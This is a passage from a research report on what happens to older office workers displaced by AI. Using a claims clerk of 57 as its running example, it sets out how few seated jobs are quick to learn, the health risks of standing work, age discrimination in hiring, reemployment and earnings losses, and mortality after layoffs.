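Few of the jobs that a displaced clerk could learn in a few weeks can be done sitting down. About 34% of US workers have jobs that take a month or less to learn, which the Social Security Administration calls unskilled. Only 3.6% of workers, or about 5.6 million people, have jobs that are both unskilled and sedentary, according to *The physical exertion requirements of unskilled work*. About one unskilled job in ten is therefore sedentary, compared with about three in ten of all jobs.

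The five occupations with the most of these jobs are general office clerks, customer service representatives, receptionists, secretaries and medical secretaries. Together they have about 2.5 million, or 44% of the total. All five are office occupations that AI can affect in much the same way as claims clerks. If AI reduces the number of claims clerks, it will probably also reduce the number of seated jobs that a former claims clerk could learn quickly. She would compete for them with other displaced office workers, many of them younger.

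There are few seated jobs outside the office. About 232,000 school bus drivers do unskilled sedentary work, though they need to use pedals and climb steps. Security guards spend 62% of the day on their feet, and unskilled guards with light jobs outnumber those with sedentary jobs nine to one.

Light work, the next step up in physical demand, offers far more choice. Unskilled light jobs make up 13.5% of all employment, and fast-food workers, retail salespersons and cashiers together hold about six million of them. This gives a healthy 57-year-old who tires easily but has no particular limitation many options, while the clerk with arthritis cannot take most of these jobs because they require standing.

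### How many people in their late fifties could do it

Well over 10 million older Americans have physically challenging jobs, according to the National Academy of Social Insurance's *Older Workers in Physically Challenging Jobs Need Stronger Social Insurance Supports*. Among workers aged 58 and over in 2014, these jobs employed just over 40% of White men and more than 60% of Latino workers. Age alone therefore does not prevent someone from doing this work, but these figures leave out people who left because their backs or knees gave out.

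Physical capacity falls with age, even in healthy people. *Physical work capacity in older adults* (Kenny et al., 2008) puts the average decline between 40 and 60 at about 20%, as the heart, lungs and muscles lose some of their reserve. The jobs do not get easier, so a task that took half of a cleaner's capacity at 40 takes more than 60% of it at 60. The Academy describes a "50s cliff", when warehouse and home health work can go from difficult to impossible.

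In *How Older Workers Adapt to New Disability*, the financial journalist Blanton describes a study in which one in four workers who were still healthy in their mid-fifties developed a condition over the next few years that made work harder. Some had a sudden illness such as a heart attack, but many had conditions that had slowly worsened. Nearly three quarters of those with a new disability left the labor force before their full retirement age, compared with a third of the others.

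Of 100 workers who are healthy at 55, about 25 develop a disability, and some 18 of those stop working early. About 25 of the other 75 also stop early. If the workers with disabilities had left at the same rate as the others, only about eight would have gone, so disability is associated with roughly ten extra early departures per 100 workers. Some of those people might have left anyway, since poor health is more common among people with low pay and few prospects at work.

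One in four is probably too low for desk workers moving into physical jobs. The study counts a condition only if it makes work harder, and bad knees don't make it much harder to process insurance claims. A clerk could report no work limitation throughout her fifties, then discover one in her first week working at a hotel. The figure also excludes people who already had a disability in their mid-fifties. If, purely for illustration, one in five people did, only about 60 of every 100 would reach their early sixties without a condition that made work harder.

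Some disabilities do not rule out physical work, so disability rates can overstate how many people are unable to do it. Someone with poor hearing or diabetes may be able to clean offices for years, and some people with back pain do better when they move around than when they sit. Most desk workers in their late fifties could probably start a light job on their feet, but perhaps a third or more either could not start one or could not continue until they retired. This estimate is rough, and measuring how long displaced desk workers can actually stand, lift and climb would give a better one.

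### Backs, knees and hearts

The evidence that standing at work causes pain is strongest for the back. Coenen and colleagues (2018), in *Associations of occupational standing with musculoskeletal symptoms*, combined earlier studies and found that people who stood for more than four hours a working day had about 1.3 times the odds of low back symptoms. Every physical job in the table above requires more than four hours of standing in a full day. Most of the studies questioned people only once, so they could have missed anyone who had already left a standing job because of pain, which would make standing look safer than it is.

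For the clerk, the knees matter more. *Occupational Risk in Knee Osteoarthritis* (Wang et al., 2020) pooled 71 studies and found that people in physically demanding occupations had about 50% higher odds of knee osteoarthritis than people in sedentary ones. Kneeling, squatting and heavy lifting are usually blamed. The finding is about developing the disease over a working life, not how fast an existing case gets worse in a new job, but the same loads press on a joint that has already lost some of its cartilage.

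Standing may also strain the heart. When someone stands still for hours, blood collects in the legs and the heart has to work harder to bring it back. In *The Relationship Between Occupational Standing and Sitting and Incident Heart Disease*, Smith and colleagues (2018) followed 7,320 Ontario workers for 12 years, all free of heart disease at the start. People in mainly standing occupations were about twice as likely to develop it as people in mainly sitting ones. The estimate is imprecise because few people fell ill, and the researchers inferred how long people stood from their occupations rather than measuring it. For jobs that mixed sitting, standing and walking, the risk appeared lower for men and higher for women.

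These findings seem to contradict the usual advice to be more active. In *The physical activity paradox in cardiovascular disease and all-cause mortality*, Holtermann and colleagues (2021) studied leisure-time and work activity separately, following about 104,000 adults in Copenhagen for a median of ten years. People who were very active in their leisure time were 40% less likely to die during the study than people who were inactive in theirs. People who were very active at work were 27% more likely to die than people with inactive jobs, and 35% more likely to have a heart attack, a stroke or a similar event. The researchers adjusted for smoking, income, education and other differences.

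Holtermann and others have proposed several explanations. A runner might exercise for half an hour, hard enough to strengthen the heart, and then rest. A cleaner works all day at a level too low to improve her fitness but high enough to keep her heart rate and blood pressure up, and heavy lifting raises her blood pressure further. She has to work again the next morning whether or not she has recovered, and she can't slow down on a bad day as a runner would. If this account is right, the harm depends less on the activity than on the lack of control and rest, so shorter shifts and more breaks should reduce it.

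Critics suspect that the harm attributed to these jobs comes from other parts of workers' lives. Cleaners and laborers earn less, smoke more and often had poorer childhoods than office workers, and no questionnaire can fully measure these differences. Dalene and colleagues (2021) tested the idea in *Occupational physical activity and longevity in working men in Norway*, using health surveys of more than 400,000 people linked to death records. After they accounted for differences such as education, income and smoking, men with physically active jobs lived longer than men who sat at work. Two very large studies from neighboring countries thus used similar methods and found opposite results.

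People in poor health also tend to leave physical jobs or never take them, so those who remain are fitter than average. This sorting leads studies that compare cleaners with office workers to understate the harm cleaning does. Poverty has the opposite effect, making physical work look worse than it is, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. Researchers usually adjust for health at the start of the study, but this solves only part of the problem because someone's health at that point may already reflect 20 years of the same work.

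The dispute over early death also concerns men more than women. *Do highly physically active workers die early?* (Coenen et al., 2018) pooled data on almost 194,000 people and found that men with very active jobs had an 18% higher risk of early death than men with inactive ones. Women with very active jobs had a slightly lower risk than other women, though the difference could be due to chance. Most claims clerks are women, so the evidence for early death is weakest for the people most likely to make this move. The evidence on backs and knees is a better reason for concern, and damage there can end a career.

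Sitting all day isn't healthy either. A desk worker with sound joints who becomes a home care aide would spend about a third of her day sitting and the rest on her feet, and she might well feel better. The danger is greater in jobs with almost no sitting and for people who already have a condition that standing aggravates.

### Starting at 57

None of these studies separates out people who began physical work in their fifties. They classify people by the jobs they had when the study started, and most people in physical jobs at 57 have done similar work for decades. People who start late differ from them in ways that partly offset each other.

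A worker who starts a physical job at 57 has spared her body 30 years of lifting. If the harm builds up slowly, much of it may not appear in the ten years before she retires. But her longer-serving colleagues are the ones who were fit enough to stay, and she has not been through that selection. She may have a bad knee that neither she nor her employer knows about. She is also new to the job. Breslin and Smith (2006), in *Trial by fire*, found that workers of all ages in Ontario were much more likely to have an injury that kept them off work in their first month than after a year in the job. A younger recruit usually recovers from a strained back within weeks, but recovery may take longer at 57.

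The first months are probably the most dangerous for a late starter, and her main risk is probably an injury or a flare-up that forces her to quit, not an early death. Even long-serving aides her age are more likely than older workers in most office occupations to stop working within a year. Researchers could settle much of this by linking workers' compensation claims to employment records and comparing people who moved from desks to care work at 55 with aides of the same age who had done the job for years.

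### Chairs, adjustments and hoists

Some of the standing is unnecessary. Supermarket cashiers in much of Europe work sitting down, while in the United States fewer than 1% of cashiers had sedentary jobs in 2024. British regulations require a seat for anyone who can do a substantial part of the work sitting. California requires employers to provide suitable seats when the nature of the work reasonably permits sitting.

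California's seating rule had little force until cashiers went to court. In *Kilby v. CVS Pharmacy* (2016), the state's Supreme Court ruled that a worker's right to a seat depends on the tasks she does at a particular place, such as the checkout, and not on her job as a whole. An employer could no longer refuse a cashier a stool just because she spent other parts of her shift stocking shelves. Two years later Walmart agreed to pay $65 million to settle a claim by its California cashiers. Employers can still argue that a seat would make the service worse or not fit behind the counter.

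These laws have probably eased the work of many cashiers, but there is little evidence on whether they improve health or keep older people in work for longer. Of the jobs in the table, retail has the most to gain from them because cashiers stay in one place, but retail employment is shrinking. The laws can't do much for the jobs that are growing, since an aide helping a client into the bath or a cleaner making beds can't do that work sitting down.

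The Americans with Disabilities Act gives individual workers a stronger claim, because it requires employers with at least 15 staff to make reasonable adjustments for a worker with a disability unless the cost or disruption would be excessive. Official guidance gives the example of a cashier with lupus who asks for a stool because standing exhausts her. But an employer doesn't have to remove the essential duties of a job. A shop might have to give her a stool at the checkout but could turn her down for a job that consists of stocking shelves. A care agency could say that moving clients is essential. Families who hire their own aides usually employ far fewer than 15 people, so the law usually doesn't cover them.

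*Employer Accommodation and Labor Supply of Disabled Workers* (Hill, Maestas and Mullen, 2016) used a long-running survey of Americans over 50 and found that only about a quarter of workers with a new disability received any help from their employer. Those who did were more likely to be still working two years later, though part of that difference may be because employers do more for workers they want to keep. A newcomer is in a weaker position than the workers in this study, whose employers already knew them. The clerk would have to ask a stranger, and she might reasonably fear that she wouldn't be hired if she mentioned her knees at the interview.

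In care work, the most promising adjustment is equipment that takes the client's weight. *An evaluation of a "best practices" musculoskeletal injury prevention program in nursing homes* (Collins et al., 2004) followed six nursing homes that bought mechanical lifts, trained their staff to use them and told them to stop lifting residents by hand. Workers' compensation claims for injuries from moving residents fell by more than half, and the savings covered the cost in less than three years. The study compared the homes before and after the change without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. A 2011 review by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that teaching people how to lift did not prevent back pain, and that adding assistive devices to the advice made no clear difference in the trials it covered.

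Unlike most of those trials, the nursing homes changed the rule as well as the tools. Staff were no longer supposed to lift by hand at all, and managers were there to enforce it. This is hard to copy in home care. A hoist takes up space in a bedroom, someone has to pay for it, and the client may not want it. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, only 16.5% of personal care aides have a supervisor in the immediate work area, so an aide who finds a client on the floor usually has to decide alone whether to lift her.

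## Which new jobs displaced older workers can get

A displaced clerk's ability to do home care matters only if an agency offers her the job and she doesn't find something easier first. Just over half of Americans aged 55 and over who lost a long-held job between 2023 and 2025 were working again in January 2026. People who find new work often earn less than before, and older women who apply for office jobs hear back less often than older women who apply to shops. Nobody seems to have published a count of former office workers who end up in physical service jobs, but there is enough evidence to explain why some would.

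### Back in work by January 2026

The table uses Bureau of Labor Statistics data to show what long-tenured displaced workers were doing in January 2026. Long-tenured workers are those who had held the lost job for at least three years.

| Age | Working | Unemployed and looking | Neither working nor looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 to 54 | 72.9% | 18.1% | 9.0% |
| 55 to 64 | 57.3% | 21.8% | 20.8% |
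| 65 and over | 38.6% | 12.4% | 48.9% |

Displaced workers aged 55 to 64 are only slightly more likely than younger ones to be looking for work, but more than twice as likely to have stopped looking. The difference in how many have stopped looking accounts for about three quarters of the employment gap between the two groups. Some of those who stopped have happily retired and others have given up, but the official categories do not separate them. The interviews took place anywhere from a few weeks to three years after people lost their jobs, so some of those counted as unemployed will have found work since.

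Among men aged 55 to 64, the share who had left the labor force fell 17 percentage points in two years, to about 20%. Some of that drop could be chance because the group is small, but the share would also fall if fewer men could afford to retire.

Displaced office workers tend to keep looking for work. Of the 316,000 people of all ages who lost long-held jobs in office and administrative support, nearly 30% were unemployed in January 2026, compared with 18% of all long-tenured displaced workers. Fewer than 7% had left the labor force, and 64% were back in work, which is close to the average. People who had worked in insurance did worse, with 55% back in work and a quarter out of the labor force, although at 78,000 people this group is barely large enough for the Bureau to publish figures. About 45% of long-tenured workers received written notice of the layoff, but it made no measurable difference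 to their chances of finding work.

Among displaced workers who went from one full-time job to another and reported both wages, 51% earned less than before, and 27% earned at least a fifth less. In the previous survey, two years earlier, about 38% earned less. These figures understate the loss of earnings because they leave out the 197,000 people who lost full-time jobs and came back part-time.

The Bureau does not publish pay by age, but *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) reviews much of the older research that covers it. Couch and Placzek (2010) found that older workers lost more than twice as much in earnings as younger ones. Farber (2017) found that displaced workers aged 55 to 64 were 16 percentage points less likely to be reemployed than those aged 35 to 44. The gap in the 2026 survey is also about 16 points, measured against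 everyone aged 25 to 54, so the age penalty long predates today's AI.

### Layoffs from AI-exposed jobs

Pierfrancesco Mei, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, used the same government survey to see whether people who lose AI-exposed jobs fare worse than other displaced workers. According to Lichtenberg, Mei's sample covers more than 15,000 people who lost jobs between 2016 and 2025. People displaced from exposed jobs since 2025 took about a month longer than others to find work, and a year after the layoff the share still unemployed was about 10 percentage points higher among them.

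Workers under 35 waited about three extra weeks for a full-time job, compared with about five for workers 35 and older. The younger workers also held fewer temporary jobs before finding full-time work and were less likely to hold a second job alongside it.

These are early results, and the one-year figure looks the least reliable. Interviewers collected the latest answers in January 2026, so only people who lost their jobs at the start of 2025 could have been out of work for a year. We also learn little about a 57-year-old from a split at 35, because it puts a 40-year-old programmer and a 62-year-old clerk in the same group. If the age gap keeps widening after 35, as the government figures suggest, five weeks is too low for the clerk.

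Mei compares the effects with those of earlier technologies, which he and Jessica Rindels measured in an April study. The study followed more than 20,000 people from two generations, one born in the 1950s and 1960s and the other in the 1980s, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Goldman just looked at 40 years of data on the ‘scarring’ effects*. Mei and Rindels identified the occupations where technology had cut employment most in each decade since 1980, then tracked the people who lost jobs in them.

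Over the ten years after a layoff, the earnings of workers displaced by technology grew nearly 10 percentage points less, after inflation, than those of people who never lost a job, and 5 points less than those of other displaced workers. Workers displaced by technology tended to move into more routine jobs that involved less analysis and less contact with people, because the technology that removed their old jobs had also made their skills less valuable elsewhere.

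Younger, college-educated and urban workers lost about half as much. However, nobody in the generation born in the 1980s had reached 50, so all the evidence on workers that age comes from the older generation. A recession added about three weeks to the extra time technology-displaced workers spent out of work and five points to their extra risk of leaving the labor force. Someone who loses a claims job in the weak labor market of late 2026 may therefore do worse than the averages.

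### How far one job is from another

Losing a job costs more when the next one uses little of what the worker knows. Economists call this occupational distance, meaning how far the skills and tasks of one occupation differ from those of another. A common way to measure it is to score each occupation on a list of tasks and compare the two sets of scores. If $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the scores of occupations A and B on task $k$, the distance is

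$$d(A,B) = 1 - \frac{\sum_k a_k b_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k a_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k b_k^2}}$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two sets of scores. Occupations that combine tasks in the same proportions have a distance of 0, and occupations with no tasks in common have a distance of 1.

Suppose jobs involve only three tasks: handling records, dealing with people, and moving or lifting. With invented scores, a claims clerk might get 8, 5 and 0, a customer service representative 5, 8 and 0, and a home care aide 1, 6 and 8. The distance from claims to customer service is then 0.10, and from claims to home care 0.60. A clerk who moves to home care can mostly use her experience with upset policyholders, while her knowledge of policies and claims software is almost useless there.

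The formula gives the same distance between two jobs in either direction, but moving up has very different consequences from moving down. Manning and Aguirre summarize 2024 work by Neffke and colleagues, which found that displaced workers who moved to jobs demanding more skill caught up within seven years with what they would otherwise have earned, while those who moved to less demanding jobs never did. A task score also doesn't account for a particular person's physical limits, such as bad knees.

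Workers with longer tenure lose more pay when they move to an equally different job. A clerk who has spent 20 years at one insurer knows its products, its computer system and which colleague can settle a disputed claim. Her pay reflects this knowledge, and perhaps also two decades of annual raises. Another insurer would pay for some of what she knows, and a care agency for very little of it. Mei found that people who had spent less time in the lost job recovered better, and suggests that their skills were less tied to one occupation. Davis and von Wachter's 2011 study found larger long-term losses for workers with longer tenure, some lasting up to 20 years. Long-tenured workers are mostly older, so part of older workers' larger losses comes from tenure rather than age.

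Technology can push laid-off workers into a new occupation even when their old one survives. Braxton and Taska (2023), in *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss*, used the skill requirements in nearly all online job advertisements to measure how fast each occupation was changing. According to their summary of the same title, they compared the growth in computer and software requirements between 2007 and 2017 with displaced workers' pay before and after the layoff. Workers from the fastest-changing occupations lost the most pay, mainly because of the losses among those who switched occupations. Employers were still hiring in the old occupations but wanted newer skills, so workers without those skills moved to lower-paying jobs that used the skills they had.

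Braxton and Taska attribute 45% of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. The other 55% includes losses among people who moved to lower-paid occupations for other reasons, such as a plant closing or having to move house.

AI may not follow the same pattern. Between 2007 and 2017, a bookkeeper could in principle learn the new software and go back to bookkeeping. If AI does most of the claims work, a claims clerk who retrains may still find few claims jobs to go back to. In other occupations, AI could lower the skill a job requires, making it easier for outsiders to enter, though probably at lower pay. It is too early to tell which effect will be larger.

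### The exposed workers least able to adapt

Occupational distance is one of several factors that determine how well a person gets through a layoff. Manning, of the research group GovAI, and Aguirre combined four of them into an index of "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations, which together employ 95.9% of US workers. The four are workers' readily available savings minus debts, how well their skills transfer to other occupations, how dense employment is where they live, and the share of them who are 55 or over. A higher share of older workers lowers the score. Skills count for more if they transfer to occupations that the government expects to grow.

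Manning and Aguirre compared the index with an existing score of AI exposure. The two are positively correlated (0.5) because many exposed jobs belong to well-paid professionals in large cities. Of the 37.1 million workers in the most exposed quarter of the workforce, 26.5 million are in occupations with above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million workers, or 4.2% of the sample, are in occupations that fall in both the most exposed quarter and the quarter least able to adapt.

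*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that 86% of these 6.1 million workers are women. Their largest occupations are general office clerks (2.5 million), secretaries and administrative assistants (1.7 million), receptionists (965,000) and medical secretaries (831,000). All four are also among the five occupations with the most seated jobs that are quick to learn. The obvious occupations for a claims clerk with bad knees are therefore those whose current workers would struggle most after a layoff.

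Koca (2025), in *AI Automation and Labor Market Outcomes*, points out that exposed workers can limit their losses by moving to their next-best occupation, but that this creates competition for the people who already work in it. A receptionist who has never worked with AI may have to compete with former claims clerks for the same vacancy.

The index rates whole occupations, so it misses differences between the workers in them. Manning and colleagues give the example of two computer network architects, whose occupation scores well. One is 30, lives in San Francisco and has worked in several industries. The other is 56 and has spent a whole career at one small firm in a smaller market. Office clerks differ too, as some have paid off their houses while others have a month's rent in the bank. An index that counts the share of older workers in an occupation cannot show how much worse off those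 workers are, and a good average score can hide them entirely.

Savings let a displaced worker search for longer and reduce her hardship somewhat, but Card and colleagues found in 2007 that severance pay worth two months' earnings lengthened the search without noticeably raising the wage in the next job. Most of the research behind the index concerns isolated layoffs, in which similar jobs still existed elsewhere. If AI affects a whole group of related occupations at once, the number of vacancies may matter more than anything about the worker, as Manning and colleagues acknowledge.

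### How employers treat older applicants

The clearest evidence on hiring comes from experiments with invented applicants. Neumark, Burn and Button sent more than 40,000 made-up applications for over 13,000 real vacancies in 12 US cities for *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019). Employers could tell from the year applicants finished high school that they were about 30, 50 or 65. The applicants sought jobs as administrative assistants, shop assistants, janitors or security guards. The table shows how often employers called back the youngest and oldest applicants for office and shop jobs.

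| Applicants | Age 29 to 31 | Age 64 to 66 |
|---|---|---|
| Women, administrative assistant | 14.4% | 7.6% |
| Women, shop assistant | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Men, shop assistant | 20.9% | 14.7% |

For office jobs, the callback rate for women of about 50 was 10.3%, so the decline had begun well before retirement age. A woman of 65 would have to send about 13 office applications to get one callback, compared with seven for a woman of 30. The older woman would need only five or six applications for shop jobs, although her age counts against her there too. An older clerk who applies widely and takes the first offer could easily end up in a job that keeps her standing, without having set out to do physical work.

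The evidence of discrimination is strong for women, especially those near retirement age. For men, it weakened considerably after Neumark and colleagues corrected for possible biases in the method. The experiment measured callbacks rather than job offers, and its made-up applicants couldn't find work through people they knew, as real older applicants often do. It also didn't test care jobs, where agencies short of aides may worry less about an applicant's age but more about back injuries.

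US law has banned employers from discriminating against workers 40 and over since 1967, but applicants who never get a call seldom learn why. Some of the reluctance to hire older workers may also come from how long employers expect them to stay after training. An employer has less to gain from teaching a new system to someone it expects to stay five years than to someone it expects to stay 20, even though younger recruits often don't stay that long.

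In *Do Job Opportunities Decline with Age?* (1988), Hutchens found that newly hired older workers were concentrated in fewer industries and occupations than either newly hired younger workers or older workers in general. Many firms were therefore keeping older staff in jobs for which they would not hire a newcomer of the same age. Hirsch, Macpherson and Hardy (2000), in *Occupational Age Structure and Access for Older Workers*, found that barriers to hiring older workers were highest in occupations where pay rises steeply with experience, where employers offer pensions and where people use computers. Employers may still keep older workers in jobs they would not hire them for, but the barriers may be in different occupations now that computers are everywhere and traditional pensions are rare.

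### When many older people lose jobs at once

Levy Yeyati, an economist at Universidad Torcuato Di Tella in Buenos Aires, has modeled what happens to these individual difficulties when the whole pool of displaced workers gets older. In Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Old to Adjust*, automation spreads slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. Each displaced worker waits in a retraining system of limited capacity until one of two things happens: she finishes retraining and moves to a new kind of job, or she gives up and leaves the labor force for good. If $\rho$ is the yearly rate at which workers finish and $\mu$ the yearly rate at which they give up, and both stay constant, the chance of eventually giving up is

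$$P(\text{gives up}) = \frac{\mu}{\rho + \mu}$$

Levy Yeyati assumes that older workers finish at 60% of the rate of younger workers, or 0.12 a year compared with 0.20. He also assumes that older workers are more likely to give up and that they respond less to the pay on offer. Everyone becomes more likely to give up as the system gets more crowded.

Under Levy Yeyati's settings, with pay near its starting level in the model and crowding held constant, about 26% of older workers and no younger ones give up when new arrivals fill half of the system's capacity. When arrivals match capacity, 46% of older workers and 20% of younger ones give up. This is why he concludes that rapid automation and an older workforce do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects, and that a country whose displaced workers are older should adopt automation more slowly.

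In an extension to the model, AI displaces mostly young people at first and experienced workers later, which fits the payroll evidence that AI has so far mostly reduced the hiring of young people. Older people still make up a disproportionate share of those who leave work for good, because they have a harder time recovering from each job loss. Few older workers may be losing jobs to AI, but those who do could still account for much of the lasting damage.

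Levy Yeyati's model assumes that older workers do worse, so it can't be used as evidence that they do. His 60% figure comes from research on how workers adjust to changes in trade, not to AI. The model also counts everyone who leaves the labor force as a loss, although some 63-year-olds with good pensions are glad to retire, and he leaves the choice to retire for later work. The model is mainly useful for showing that a worker's chances depend on how many others are looking at the same time, so the experience of people who lost office jobs one by one may be a poor guide if thousands lose them in the same year.

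### From a desk to a physical service job

Published data do not show how many displaced older office workers go into care, cleaning, food service or shop work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reports which occupations people lost and whether they are working again, but not which occupations they went to. Interviewers do ask employed people about their current occupation, so a researcher could use the individual records to compare it with the one they lost.

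The survey sample is too small to show much about where older displaced office workers found jobs. If displaced office workers have the same mix of ages as other long-tenured displaced workers, about 100,000 of the 316,000 were 55 or over. If those older workers found work at the usual rate for their age, roughly 50,000 were employed in January 2026. Each adult in the survey represents roughly 3,000 people, so the survey would include fewer than 20 of them. Combining surveys from many years, as Mei did, would give a large enough sample, but most of the people in it would have lost their jobs before AI could do office work.

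Private data also don't show which jobs displaced older workers get. Revelio Labs' *AI Prompts a Rise in Career Changes* (2026) reports that about 38.5% of people who switch jobs now move to a different category of work, up from 35% in 2019. The company does not report separate figures for older workers or for people who lost their jobs. The new jobs it highlights are AI project coordinator, AI engineer and data center technician, which are unlikely choices for a 57-year-old with a high school diploma. Revelio also relies heavily on online career profiles, which home care aides are probably less likely to have than engineers, so its data may miss older workers who move into home care.

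Indirect evidence suggests that a substantial minority of displaced older workers who find work take a physical service job. When computers replaced routine work, older workers who left it were more likely than younger ones to move into lower-paid manual jobs. Care agencies have vacancies for jobs that take little time to learn, and shops call back older female job applicants more often than offices do. But many displaced clerks will find other office jobs, at least for now, because offices still replace people who leave. People with degrees and savings can also wait longer for a job they prefer.

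If one in five of the 50,000 took a physical service job, that would be 10,000 people over three years, far fewer than the 847,300 jobs the government expects home care to add in a decade. On these numbers, a shortage of physical jobs is unlikely to stop older office workers from finding work. The pay, the physical demands or an employer's doubts about their age are more likely obstacles.

### What the move costs a claims clerk

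The median claims clerk earned $48,450 in 2024. The median home health or personal care aide earned $34,900 that year, or about $16.78 an hour, according to the Bureau's *Occupational Outlook Handbook*. At these wages, a clerk who became a full-time aide would earn $13,550 a year less, a cut of 28%. That would put the clerk among the roughly one-quarter of reemployed full-time workers who lose at least a fifth of their pay.

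Suppose she loses her job on her 57th birthday, searches for six months and then works as an aide until 67. Without the layoff, she would have earned $48,450 a year for ten years, or $484,500 in 2024 dollars. As an aide, she earns $34,900 a year for nine and a half years, or $331,550. She loses $152,950, about $24,000 of it from missed pay during the search and the rest from the lower wage.

The table compares this with other possibilities, each after the same six-month search. Customer service representatives earned a median of $42,830 in 2024, according to the *Handbook*.

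| What she does after the search | Yearly pay | Earnings lost by age 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service, full-time | $42,830 | $78,000 |
| Home care, full-time | $34,900 | $153,000 |
| Home care, 25 hours a week | $21,800 | $277,000 |
| Home care, full-time until 62, then no work | $34,900, then nothing | $327,000 |
| Home care, one three-hour visit each weekday | $13,100 | $360,000 |

The first two rows differ because of occupational distance. A seated job close to the clerk's old one halves her loss, if she can get it. Hours matter even more. The full-time home care figure is based on 40 paid hours a week, but many aides work fewer because clients want help in the morning and the evening, and the hours between may go unpaid. Because of her knees, the clerk might manage only the single daily visit in the last row, which would leave her with about 27% of her old pay.

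These sums leave out health insurance and the reduction in her Social Security pension. Home care jobs often come without health insurance, and Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, starts at 65, so she may have to arrange her own coverage for eight years. The pension formula averages earnings over 35 years, and at her level of pay, each extra dollar of average monthly earnings adds 32 cents to the monthly pension. Spread over those 420 months, a loss of $152,950 lowers her average by $364 a month and her pension at 67 by at most about $117 a month. The reduction would be smaller if she already has 35 years of decent earnings.

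In other ways, the table overstates the loss. Unemployment benefits could replace up to about half of her pay during the search, depending on the state, and she would owe less tax on lower earnings. More importantly, many claims clerks would not have worked until 67 anyway. If the clerk had a 12% chance of stopping work each year whichever job she held, the same as older people in exposed jobs, her expected loss if she moved to full-time home care would be about $99,000.

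That is still around two years of her old salary, and it assumes she finds a job within six months. Many people her age will not find work that quickly, and the wait itself may harm them.

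## What losing a job does to an older worker's health

Men who lose a long-held job in a plant closure or mass layoff are much more likely to die in the next few years than similar men who keep theirs. The long-run effect is smaller for men who are older when they lose the job, and close to zero for those past 60. Researchers have studied women far less, and in Sweden women's overall death rate did not rise after job loss. For a 57-year-old claims clerk, depression, heavy drinking and a gap in health insurance are more likely than an early death, and all three make it harder to find another job.

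### Illness as a cause of job loss

People without jobs are in worse health than people with them, partly because illness can lead to job loss. Heavy drinking can make people miss shifts, and untreated depression can lead to mistakes, so managers may choose these workers first when the company needs to cut staff. Comparing them with the colleagues who stayed can then make the layoff appear to cause illnesses that came before it.

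Plant closures largely avoid this problem because everyone loses their job, whatever their health. Mass layoffs also help, since they follow a fall in the firm's business rather than a change in one worker's health. But managers still choose whom to let go in a mass layoff. Workers with good prospects may also leave when they see a closure coming, so those who stay until the last day may be less healthy than the workforce was two years earlier.

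### Deaths in Pennsylvania, Sweden and Denmark

The best-known American evidence comes from *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009), which linked the earnings records of 21,573 Pennsylvania men to federal death records. Each man had the same main employer from 1974 to 1979, a firm with at least 50 workers. A man counted as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's employment had fallen at least 30% below its peak. The study excluded men who died in the year of the layoff, because a death could otherwise be mistaken for a job loss.

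Death rates in the year after job loss were 50% to 100% higher than expected, and 20 years later they were still 10% to 15% higher. If death rates stay elevated for life, a man displaced at 40 would die 1 to 1.5 years earlier on average. To check whether the gap arose because firms laid off their sickest men, Sullivan and von Wachter also compared everyone at the shrinking firms, including the men who stayed, with similar men at stable firms. That comparison does not depend on which men managers chose to lay off, and the effects were about the same size.

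The men were in their late thirties on average, and age made a large difference. Deaths jumped in the first years after a layoff at every age, but the increase was significantly smaller among men near retirement. Men displaced in their fifties lost less life expectancy than men displaced in their thirties and forties. Sullivan and von Wachter attribute this mostly to money, because an older man has fewer years of lower pay ahead of him and is closer to a pension and Medicare. Displacement cost the youngest age group about 12% of their remaining lifetime earnings and the oldest about 4%.

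*Does Job Loss Shorten Life?* (Eliason and Storrie, 2009) covers the workers who lost jobs in every workplace closure in Sweden in 1987 and 1988. Job loss raised men's risk of death by 44% over the first four years and had no effect after that. Women's overall risk did not change. Suicides and alcohol-related deaths roughly doubled in the short run for both sexes. These estimates combine workers of different ages, so they give little guidance on people in their late fifties.

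The Danish study is the largest of the three. Browning and Heinesen (2011), in *Effect of Job Loss Due to Plant Closure on Mortality and Hospitalisation*, followed 33,070 men aged 20 to 60 whose workplaces closed between 1986 and 2002. They compared them with a much larger group of men at workplaces that stayed open. Closures are more common at small, young firms, so the researchers estimated each man's probability $p$ of working at a closing plant from his age, pay, industry, past hospital stays and other characteristics. Each man in the comparison group then received the weight

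$$w = \frac{p}{1-p}$$

before a small adjustment to make the two groups the same size. A man with a 20% chance of being at a closing plant counts as 0.25 of a person, and a man with a 2% chance counts as about 0.02. The weighted group closely resembles the men who lost their jobs, including in their health three to five years earlier. The table shows how much more common each outcome was among the displaced men.

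| Outcome | Year of closure | Over 4 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | +84% | +36% | +10% |
| Death from heart or circulatory disease | +139% | +54% | +16% |
| Death from cancer | +38%* | +15%* | +3%* |
| Suicide | +331% | +86% | +13%* |
| Hospital stay for heart or circulatory disease | +8%* | +3%* | +2%* |
| Hospital stay for mental illness | +61% | +31% | +20% |
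| Hospital stay for alcohol-related disease | +70% | +30% | +23% |

(An asterisk marks a difference that could be due to chance.)

The version published in 2012 puts the rise in deaths in the first year at 79%, according to *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice*, a research review by a Google DeepMind team (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026).

These percentages sound more alarming than the underlying numbers of deaths. Over four years, about 14 of every 1,000 displaced men died, compared with ten of every 1,000 in the weighted comparison group. After 20 years the figures were 117 and 106. The gap in total deaths kept growing, so the early deaths were not all among frail men who would have died within a few years anyway. The men were 40 on average and fewer than a quarter were 50 or over, so the main results mostly describe workers in mid-career.

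### Why some researchers find no effect

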